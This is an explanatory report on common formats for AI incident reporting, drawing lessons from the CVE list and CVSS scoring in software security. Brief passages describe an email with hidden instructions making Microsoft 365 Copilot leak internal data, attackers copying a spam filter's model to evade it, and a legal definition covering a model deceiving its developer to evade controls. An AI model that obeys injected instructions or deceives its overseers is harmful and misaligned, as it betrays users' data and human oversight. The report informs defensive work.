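# Shared schemas for AI harm categories and safety signals across vendors

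## What a shared format for AI safety reports is

A shared format for AI safety reports is an agreed way of recording what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, with an AI system, so that different organisations and their software can read one another's records. AI companies, regulators, security researchers and the volunteers who run public databases all keep such records, mostly in their own formats. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

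### One event, four records

In an invented case, a woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a health app's chatbot on 3 March whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the chatbot says yes. The two drugs together can cause bleeding, and on 8 March she goes into hospital with a bleeding stomach. The app's maker rents the underlying language model from another company, so both vendors have a reason to record what happened, as do a regulator and the people who run a public database of AI incidents.

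| | Model developer | App company | Regulator | Public database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the record stands for | One flagged conversation | One fault, found in 40 conversations | One injured patient | One incident, with three patients |
| System | Name of the model | Version number of the app | Product registration number | Brand name of the app |
| Date | 3 March (conversation) | 11 March (fault found) | 8 March (hospital admission) | 2 April (first news story) |
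| Category | Unsafe medical advice | Missed drug interaction | Serious harm to health | Physical harm |
| Severity | Medium | Priority 1 | Serious | None given |

Each entry makes sense to whoever wrote it. The model developer has a record of a conversation that the woman's daughter flagged through a web form, but never hears about the hospital. The app company's engineers searched their logs, found the same mistake 40 times and opened one ticket for all of them. The regulator's form covers injuries. The database's editors rely on newspaper reports. The reporters found three patients but did not ask whose model the app was using.

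An official who counts the records gets four events. Adding up the cases inside them gives 45, which counts the woman with the sore knee four times. To remove the duplicates, the official would need a value that two of the records share, but no row of the table has one.

The details are made up, but they reflect real practices. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's form for reporting content sorts reports by harm, while its bug-bounty form, through which outsiders report security flaws for a reward, sorts them by type of flaw. Most of the reporting systems they compared record only the model's name, or leave the version and product to a free-text box. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many.

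### The five parts of a standard

People who call for "a standard" may want any of five things, and a standard can supply one without the others.

An identifier gives a case a name. Software security has long used CVE, a public list that gives each known software flaw a number. If someone had numbered the warfarin case and all four record-keepers had copied the number, the official could have matched their records without anyone agreeing on what "serious" means. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, follows CVE in keeping identifiers separate from categories, so editors can recategorize a case without renaming it. Someone still has to decide what counts as one case before assigning an identifier.

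A taxonomy supplies the categories, and the right ones depend on what the user wants to know. Sidhu and colleagues separate taxonomies of cause from taxonomies of harm. In the table, "missed drug interaction" is a cause and "physical harm" is a harm, and both are correct. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers contribute to, hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Its editors have not applied any of them to every record.

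A severity score grades the case, usually so that someone can decide what to deal with first. The developer rated the case "medium" for how badly the answer broke a content rule, and the engineers rated it "priority 1" for how soon they had to fix it, so the two scores don't conflict.

A schema specifies which fields a record has, which of them the reporter must fill in and what values each may take. It is less useful if nobody defines the fields. For example, the European Commission's draft template for reporting serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" could mean the day the vendor fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two companies could therefore fill in the form correctly but give end dates that aren't comparable.

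The last part is a way to transmit records. Software has to find and request the other party's records, and the parties need to agree on who may see what. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a specification from the European telecoms standards body, names five activities in exchanging cybersecurity information, of which structuring it is only one. The others are finding it, agreeing on trust and policy, requesting it and responding to requests, and making sure nobody has tampered with it in transit.

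Security engineers have built these parts separately and then fitted them together. The Security Content Automation Protocol, or SCAP, is a suite of US government specifications for exchanging information about software flaws and settings between security tools. Route Fifty (2011) described version 1.1 as seven specifications in three groups: languages, enumerations (official lists of names) and scoring systems. A bulletin from NIST (2012), the US standards agency that publishes SCAP, puts reporting formats in a separate group. The suite is still in development. *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) defines version 1.4, including rules for what to do when the component specifications conflict.

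### Flaws, hazards, incidents and signals

The four record-keepers also differ over what kind of thing they are recording. The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

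- injury or harm to the health of people, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It becomes an incident only once harm has happened, so near misses are hazards. Both terms have a "serious" grade, for deaths and comparable harm. An AI disaster is more severe than a serious incident. It disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious.

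Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, since it accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" (quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes events that could have caused harm. California's law on frontier AI requires injury or death for some "critical safety incidents" but not all. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can qualify without hurting anyone, if the deception happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

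Whether a case counts as an incident or a hazard can depend on how those terms are defined. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down its chatbot, Tessa, which had reportedly given eating advice that could harm people who came to it for help. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) lists the case among the incidents that volunteers submitted to the AI Incident Database that spring. Under the OECD's definition, however, it is a hazard until someone shows that a user was harmed.

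A flaw is a weakness that may never produce an event. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The line between flaws and hazards is blurry, because the OECD's definition of a hazard covers circumstances as well as events, and extends to elements of a system's design and training. A safety signal is evidence that one of these may be present, such as an anomaly in the logs or a conversation flagged by a filter. Signals are often false alarms, and some come from people. A 2025 analysis by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

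In the warfarin case, the flaw is the model's tendency to approve the combination. If a pharmacist had stopped the woman at the counter, the case would have been a near miss, which counts as a hazard. Because she bled, it is an incident, and the daughter's complaint is a signal. The app company's ticket describes the flaw and the regulator's file describes the incident, so the official needs to link the two records. Merging them would be a mistake even if they matched perfectly.

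### The case for a common format

Much of the case for a common format is that it would help reports reach every affected developer. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected several AI developers. They often had to report to several places, each with its own form. The survey found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors, so a researcher who gives up after the first form leaves the other companies' users exposed. A common format would make reporting easier and speed up warnings. FLARE-AI, the same team's reporting tool, turns one submission into a machine-readable file and uses the affected model's name to identify which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it.

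The other purpose of a shared format is to count incidents. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They see the same problems starting in AI, where the two largest volunteer-fed databases use conflicting definitions of harm. Researchers still pool data from different sources. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines three datasets with different definitions of harm, risk and incident into one body of 9,705 news articles. That is reasonable for a study of how organisations respond to failures, but the total is not a count of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes that the EU extend mandatory reporting to all types of incident, ideally under a common taxonomy, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. The aim is to spot changes in the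 pattern of harm as they happen, as epidemiologists do with disease.

All this is stronger evidence that fragmentation causes problems than that a common format would help. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers test prototypes on real flaws, but they leave it to future research to determine whether their tool increases the number of reports or speeds up the response.

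### The case against

A common format can be adopted too early. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". The taxonomy's owners could keep revising it, but each revision would make new figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

Categories can also hide what does not fit them. People choosing from a drop-down menu pick the nearest option, so the first few cases of a new kind of failure are filed under an old heading, just when noticing them would be most useful. *The Agent Incident Registry* marks the records that its taxonomy does not cover, which at least keeps them visible. Longpre and colleagues concede that any list of reportable flaws reflects a view of how AI ought to behave that others may dispute. They also concede that large companies will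 find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to a common format.

These objections apply most strongly to categories and severity scores and hardly at all to identifiers, because people can assign a case number without judging the case. They would matter less if formats were easy to replace and the people filling them in had no stake in the result.

Formats become hard to replace because their value depends on how many organisations use them. Ten organisations with ten private formats need 45 mappings to translate between every pair; with a common format they need ten, one each. At fifty organisations the figures are 1,225 and 50. Each organisation that joins therefore gives others more reason to join and existing users more reason to stay. An organisation that moves alone to a better format can no longer exchange records directly with the other 49, so each waits for the rest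 to move. Changing formats also means either recoding old records or giving up comparisons between years. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, urge countries to align their reporting now because doing it afterwards would be "costly and inefficient". The difficulty of changing later is as good a reason to choose the format carefully as it is to agree early.

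Gaming begins when something depends on the number. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less accurate once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in the 1970s. The count of serious incidents roughly tracks the harm while nobody's reputation depends on it. If customers or regulators start ranking vendors by that count, the app company can lower its figure by fixing the chatbot, which is probably the most expensive option and the only one that makes patients safer. It can also grade a short hospital stay as less than serious, file 40 dangerous conversations as one incident, or stop searching its logs. Companies have an especially strong incentive to stop searching under a rule like Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, where the outer deadline for a report runs from the day the company becomes aware of the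 incident.

### Four questions for each format

Which of these forces prevails varies by format, and the older formats in software security and content moderation have been around long enough to study. The main questions are who adopted the format and why, how people gamed it and whether anyone caught them, how hard it was to change once its users knew its flaws, and whether it helped anyone respond to an incident. The reason for adopting it matters because a company that joins to save its engineers time will fill in the records more carefully than one that joins to satisfy a customer's checklist. Evidence that the format helped with incidents would be a flaw that a vendor fixed sooner, or an attack that a second company blocked, because someone else's record arrived in a form it could use. Wide adoption alone doesn't show this.

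## Common names for software flaws: the CVE list

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the oldest of the four formats from software security and content moderation.

### Ten names for one flaw

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started the list because its security staff used scanners and intrusion detectors from several vendors, and each tool had its own database of flaws. One flaw, discovered in 1991, let intruders get into a network file system called NFS by guessing file handles. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, found it in one scanner as "NFS file handle guessing check" and in a rival's database as "nfs-guess". A public advisory covered it, along with other flaws, under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". When Mann and Christey tried to count the flaws in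 NFS, their four sources gave 4, 6, 13 and 20. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), another flaw had ten names, and administrators who could not tell which flaw a tool had reported could not apply the fix.

Several groups were already working on taxonomies of flaws but had not agreed on one. Mann and Christey decided to make a list without waiting for agreement, following a precedent from chemistry. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged them in a table. The list may have let chemists communicate well enough to find that arrangement. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) describes the design that followed. Each entry needed only a unique name and enough description to distinguish it from the others.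 The name was a number because a more meaningful name might have started arguments unrelated to the list.

Mann and Christey had to decide what counts as one flaw. They adopted the level of detail that existing tools mostly used, which was more specific than "buffer overflow" but more general than each separate fault in a program's code. People who want to number AI incidents have no such established practice to copy.

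MITRE's April 1999 draft listed 663 flaws. An editorial board from tool vendors, universities and elsewhere then voted on each candidate, and the CVE list had 321 records by the end of the year.

### How a flaw gets its number

The Log4Shell flaw shows how the system works today. The Apache Software Foundation maintains Log4j, free software that Java programs use to write logs. In November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team told the foundation that an attacker could run code on a server by getting a certain string of text into a log.

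Apache is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation that may assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope, usually its own products. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the person who finds a flaw reports it to the responsible authority, which assigns a number with the status "reserved". A reserved number has no public details, so the people preparing a fix can use a common label without alerting attackers. Apache reserved CVE-2021-44228 on 26 November and published the record on 10 December, after attacks had begun.

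The published record is a file that software can read. In 1999 it contained the number, a short description and a reference to further information. According to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024), it now has separate fields for the vendor, product, versions, type of flaw and impact. Since 2024 other authorised organisations have been able to add information in their own containers, but they cannot change what the numbering body wrote.

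The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, then copies the record. Its analysts have traditionally added a CVSS severity score, a code for the type of weakness and standard names for the affected products. Most scanners and downstream databases use this copy instead of the original, as *Never Emitted* (2026) points out. A scanner that finds Log4j on a company's server can match the installed version against the list and report the flaw's CVE number.

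The nickname Log4Shell would have been almost as useful as the CVE number in conversation. The number became more useful when Apache's first fix turned out to be incomplete. On 14 December Apache gave the remaining flaw its own number, CVE-2021-45046, and two more flaws in Log4j received numbers before the end of the month. A vendor could now say that its product was safe from the first flaw but still exposed to the second, and a customer's scanner could check for each. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept a public list of affected products. But the CVE list didn't show companies which of their own programs contained Log4j, and many spent weeks looking.

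### Why vendors joined

Tool makers were slow to adopt CVE. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes an October 1999 email from Marcus Ranum, who headed the intrusion-detection company NFR. Ranum wrote that the list might be "a good start", but that he would probably not rewrite NFR's alerts to use it unless there was "a huge demand", since that would mean first adding more than 500 entries to CVE. He expected other vendors to wait too.

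Demand for CVE compatibility came from customers who owned several tools and wanted to combine their output, which a vendor could make possible by mapping its own database to CVE. By 2006 there were more than 230 CVE-compatible products, according to Shostack + Friends' *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006). Regulation later added to this demand. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) lists US executive orders and the payment-card industry's security rules among the mandates that rely on NVD data. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity mentions CVE by name.

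Software vendors had a different reason to join. Until 2016 MITRE assigned virtually all the numbers itself and could not keep up. In October of that year the programme began requiring numbering bodies to write and publish their own records. A vendor that joined could decide when the record of a flaw in its product came out, and it no longer had to wait for a number. Lisa Olson of Microsoft recalls in the anniversary report that reserving a number used to take days or weeks and now takes seconds.

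| | Records published | Numbering bodies | Share from bodies of last resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 321 | 1 | 100% |
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 100% |
| 2017 | 14,644 | 78 | 50% |
| 2020 | 18,364 | 144 | 42% |
| 2023 | 28,961 | 354 | 21% |
| 2024 (to September) | 28,392 | 408 | 16% |

The figures come from the anniversary report, which elsewhere gives a count of 45 numbering bodies for 2016. *Never Emitted* reports 543 by 26 August 2026. A body of last resort numbers flaws that fall outside every other body's scope.

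The number of CVE records more than doubled between 2016 and 2017 because the programme had changed who could publish them. Flaws that would have waited in MITRE's queue, or never reached it, now appeared on the list. Anyone who treats the annual total as a measure of how unsafe software is will mistake better reporting for worse security, and the same would be true of a count of AI incidents.

### Changing the format

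The CVE format has changed over time, though even small changes have taken work. The original numbers had four digits after the year, which allowed 9,999 flaws a year. When that was no longer enough, the programme lengthened the numbers, and the makers of many products, tools and websites had to update their software. The programme introduced a structured format in 2018 and a fuller one in 2022. Old numbers stayed valid, so nobody had to renumber existing entries.

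Getting people to fill in the new fields has been harder. Since 2022, records have had a field to credit the person who found the flaw, but *Never Emitted* found that GitHub, which assigns CVE numbers for open-source software, leaves credits out of its CVE records even when its own database has them. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Without that name, a scanner cannot match the record to any software, so a person has to read the description, much as MITRE's staff did in 1999.

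### Vendors that number their own flaws

The argument for letting a vendor write the record is that it knows its own code best. But the vendor also has the most to lose, because customers may hold a long list of CVE numbers against a product. The anniversary report acknowledges that some organisations are still reluctant to disclose flaws promptly for fear of a backlash.

The security company Fortinet assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, and in 2025 it delayed publishing one. In late October it released a version of its FortiWeb firewall that fixed a flaw attackers had been using since early that month. It did not publish the number, CVE-2025-64446, until 14 November, after outside researchers had drawn attention to the attacks. Until then, customers who rely on CVE records to decide which updates are urgent had no reason to hurry.

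A record can also appear on time but describe the flaw too narrowly. In September 2023 Google published CVE-2023-4863 as a flaw in its Chrome browser. The fault was in libwebp, an image library that many other browsers and apps also use, and the makers of those products could not tell from the record that their software was affected. Google issued a second record that named the library, then withdrew it as a duplicate and corrected the first. Google's numbering staff had described the product they were responsible for, as their role requires, and nothing suggests that Google meant to hide anything.

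Outside researchers have the opposite incentive, since finding a serious flaw can bring them money or recognition. In August 2023 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, discovered that someone had obtained a CVE number for a bug they had fixed in 2019. The bug could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The NVD rated it 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asked MITRE to reject the entry, but MITRE only marked it as disputed, and the NVD later lowered the score to 3.3. In January 2024 curl became a numbering body, which let its maintainers rule on such claims first. Stopping false reports may therefore be another reason for a vendor to join, besides controlling true ones.

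The Linux kernel's developers became a numbering body the following month and took the opposite approach. They hold that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so they number nearly every fix that could matter for security, thousands a year. Security teams complained that they could not assess so many. The developers were following the rules as they read them, and they have not withheld records or published false ones. But a company that compared operating systems by their CVE totals would penalize the one that reports most freely.

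There are some checks on this. The programme has a procedure for disputing records, and a researcher can sometimes publish through an independent numbering body without the vendor's cooperation. The CVE Board, which governs the programme, has discussed cases in which more than one body claims the right to number a flaw. In *Improving CVE*, the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that members of the board set up in 2025, proposes a ticketing system that would let outsiders see the status of such a case.

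The NVD used to provide another check, because its analysts scored flaws that the vendor had already scored. Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found that 194 of 266 numbering bodies typically disagreed with the NVD on at least one component. They traced the differences to eight causes and concluded that some were justified. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that a vendor is downplaying a flaw, but it gives customers a reason to look more closely. In April 2026 NIST stopped routinely giving a second score. One expert in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* expects to miss NIST as a neutral third party and warns that a vendor might now downplay a flaw for publicity reasons.

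### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST made that change because its analysts couldn't keep up with the work. The 2016 reform had spread numbering across hundreds of organisations, but enrichment still happened largely in one place. In early 2024 the NVD slowed down and a backlog formed. By February 2026, 28,394 records were awaiting analysis, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*.

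NIST (2026) reports that the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth of NIST told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

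Since 15 April 2026, NIST has promptly enriched only the flaws that meet its risk criteria. It still lists the others, but as "lowest priority", and users can email to request a particular record. It moved everything in the backlog from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Flaws that attackers are known to be using were never in the backlog, because NIST has always handled those first.

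For many flaws, the shared format therefore now supplies only a name and whatever the numbering body chose to add. CISA fills part of the gap by enriching some records. Companies can also buy the missing details from commercial databases, but security teams without the budget have to work them out themselves. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should rebuild its vulnerability database to account for AI-assisted research.

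### The funding scare and the alternatives

The CVE list itself has had only one funder from the start, the US government, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out. MITRE operates the list under contract to CISA. In mid-April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board that the contract was about to expire. The existing records would have stayed online, but nobody would have added new ones. CISA extended the contract at the last minute. The extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026, with no commitment beyond that, according to CPO Magazine (2025).

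Members of the CVE Board responded by announcing the CVE Foundation as a possible new home for the list. CISA rejected the idea, arguing that private organisations have conflicts of interest and that the programme should stay with an agency accountable to the American public. That argument is less persuasive outside the United States, where governments and companies depend on the list but have no say over its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology wants other countries to share the cost and the governance.

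ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database in May 2025, though NIS2 had required one before the scare. The database assigns its own numbers to flaws, but the institute notes that it is built on CVE identifiers, so it would be a poor substitute if CVE stopped issuing them.

GCVE, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL announced in April 2025, goes further. Each participating organisation receives a prefix and assigns numbers under it without requesting them from a central body. Existing CVE numbers go under the prefix 0, so Log4Shell is GCVE-0-2021-44228. With this design, the loss of one funder would not stop anyone from numbering flaws. But two organisations can give the same flaw different numbers, and someone then has to find and link the duplicates, which CVE was created to make unnecessary. A draft standard for AI incidents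 copies GCVE's design.

March 2026 passed without a shutdown, and CISA was still the sole sponsor that April. Members of Congress then tried to make the programme more stable. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) later reported officials' warnings that fixed rules could make the programme harder to adapt. The proposal did not get a vote in the House, so CVE still depends on one agency's budget. Almost every security tool uses the list, but this did not secure its funding and may even have let others assume that somebody else would pay.

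### What AI has done to the list

AI has since added to the programme's workload. Starks reported that the programme had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September. On 18 November Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the year's total had reached at least 100,000. The full-year forecast of 96,000 that O'Flaherty (2026) cited a day later, in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, was therefore already out of date. If Starks's and Abdullahi's figures were counted in the same way, about a third of the year's records to that point were published in the last two months.

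Much of the evidence on what this means for security comes from Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. Firms in China and Russia could not use it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the two groups and found that the companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. The extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not found.

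Mosk could do this study because CVE records are public and uniform. Each has an identifier, a date and a vendor, and most name the finder, so Mosk could also follow outside researchers as they moved from the treated companies' code to other vendors' products. No comparable source exists for harmful behaviour in AI models. CVE records also limit the study, because they show that a vendor disclosed and fixed a flaw but not whether customers installed the fix.

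Smaller organisations had a harder year. In its notes from a July 2026 forum on AI-found flaws, for which more than 700 people registered, the CVE Program (2026) recorded that some had seen reports increase tenfold. Many of these reports were duplicates or false alarms. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can overstate severity, especially when someone asks a model for a score without making it work through the criteria. Even wrong reports now look professional, so maintainers spend longer rejecting them. Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security objected to talk of an apocalypse, arguing that CVE exists to name flaws and that only a small fraction of them need urgent action.

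In response, the programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which AI companies may number flaws that their models discover. They must provide reproducible evidence and have a human check each finding. If the affected vendor is not a numbering body, the AI company may publish a number after 72 hours, provided nobody else has. If the vendor is a numbering body, the AI company may not assign a number. This rule prevents duplicates, but it also leaves the vendor in control of its own record, even when an outside model found the flaw.

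CISA published a broader plan in September 2026 for what it calls the list's "Quality Era". Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told Starks that the programme could already measure many of the plan's proposed indicators of success but does not share the results.

### Whether a flaw in an AI model can get a number

CVE covers AI products, but mostly as software. The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues use a definition of an AI flaw that is close to the second part, but also covers policies on safety and other undesirable effects. Most of the disagreement over AI and CVE is about flaws that fit this broader definition but not CVE's.

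NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that adversarial prompts, poisoned training data and leaks from models may look like vulnerabilities but do not fit CVE's definition. It thinks CVE numbers should go to flaws in the software around the model. NVIDIA publishes its own models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the CVE programme leans the same way. CVE Board minutes describe a draft playbook on when to number flaws in AI systems, covering prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and unsafe loading of model files. The group behind the playbook emphasised that most issues arise in applications rather than in the models.

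In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send a company's internal data to an attacker without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers. That number covers only the leak in Copilot. The leak was possible because language models may obey instructions in text they were only meant to read, a tendency that also affects other vendors' assistants but has no CVE number.

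CVE-2019-20634 is closer to a flaw in a model's behaviour. Proofpoint's email filter put its machine-learning scores in message headers. Researchers collected enough scores to train a copy of the model, then used the copy to learn how to get past the original. The record still describes a security failure, since an attacker could defeat a product meant to keep attackers out.

Finding such cases in the list takes some effort. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain (such as the libraries that run models), and attacks on the AI itself.

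The health app chatbot's mistake of approving ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin would probably not qualify for a CVE number, because nobody attacked the chatbot and its answer broke no security policy. If a stranger could make the same chatbot reveal that patient's prescriptions, the app company could request a CVE number for that flaw the same day.

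## Severity scores for software flaws: CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a handful of judgements about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Security teams can use a CVE number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw, and the CVSS score is meant to measure how serious it is. An advisory council to the US government developed the system, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. The scores fall into five grades: none (0.0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0).

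### How the base score works

FIRST's version 3.1, released in 2019, divides the metrics into three groups. Base metrics describe the flaw itself, temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether attack code is circulating, and environmental metrics cover one organisation's circumstances. The vendor or whoever first reports the flaw calculates and publishes the base score. According to Cisco's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Q & A*, nobody expects that score to change afterwards. The other two groups are optional, and the scores on public lists are almost always base scores.

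There are eight base metrics, and each possible answer has a fixed weight.

| Metric | What the scorer judges | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
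| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much damage the attack does to each | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the weights into two parts. When the scope is unchanged, they are:

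- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero however easy the attack is. When the scope is changed, the calculation uses a different impact formula, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and gives more weight to attacks that require low or high privileges.

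A flaw scores 9.8, which is critical, if anyone on the internet can attack it without special conditions, an account or any action by a user, and if the attack does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8.

If the scorer decides instead that a user has to do something before the attack can work, the last 0.85 becomes 0.62 and exploitability falls to 2.84. The sum is then 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, so changing one of the eight answers lowers the flaw's rating from critical to high.

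Zhang and colleagues point out that the security company Wordfence and the NVD disagreed on whether exploiting CVE-2023-7063 requires user interaction, and so gave it different severity grades.

### How far scorers agree

FIRST intends a flaw to get the same CVSS score whoever rates it. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 CVSS users who had an average of six and a half years' experience with the system. Each scored four of eight real flaws from short descriptions. The analysis focused on attack vector, user interaction and scope, because scoring them depends least on knowing the product.

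One of the flaws, CVE-2016-1645, let an attacker take over Google Chrome with a malicious image inside a PDF. FIRST's worked example scores it 8.8, with the same answers as the second calculation above. About 70% of participants agreed with FIRST that the attack comes over the network. The other 30% called it local, since the victim's computer opens the file. Participants split 60 to 40 on a very similar flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which FIRST scores as local.

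Participants disagreed just as much about user interaction. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, the attacker plants code on a web page and it runs for anyone who visits. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. When the attacker had to get the victim to click a prepared link, 76% said interaction was required.

Participants agreed least on scope. For all five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed", and agreement was barely better than chance. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. With all other answers held constant, the disputed answers on attack vector and scope can give the Chrome flaw a score of 7.8, 8.6, 8.8 or 9.6.

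Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% of them gave at least one flaw a different grade than before. They changed 51 of 118 grades, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so they had not simply become stricter or more lenient. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of the sample had never read them. A typical assessment took five minutes.

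The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers picked flaws and metrics that experienced scorers had said caused arguments. But the flaws were familiar types. They included the top three on MITRE's 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and most participants said they often scored similar ones at work.

Organisations are inconsistent too. Zhang and colleagues grouped flaws that had the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft had given different answers within 75 of the 159 groups of its own flaws. The NVD, scoring the same flaws, had done so in 62. Some of these flaws may have differed in ways the descriptions left out, so the different answers could be correct.

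### Deadlines and the motive to shade a score

Disagreement over a decimal point matters because repair deadlines and compliance checks depend on the grade. In 2019 CISA's Binding Operational Directive 19-02 gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw on an internet-facing system and 30 days to fix a high one. Under that directive, the answer on user interaction in the worked example changes the deadline by 15 days. The payment-card industry's rules generally fail a company's external scan if it finds a flaw scored 4.0 or higher, the bottom of the "medium" range. Many companies put similar deadlines into contracts with their suppliers.

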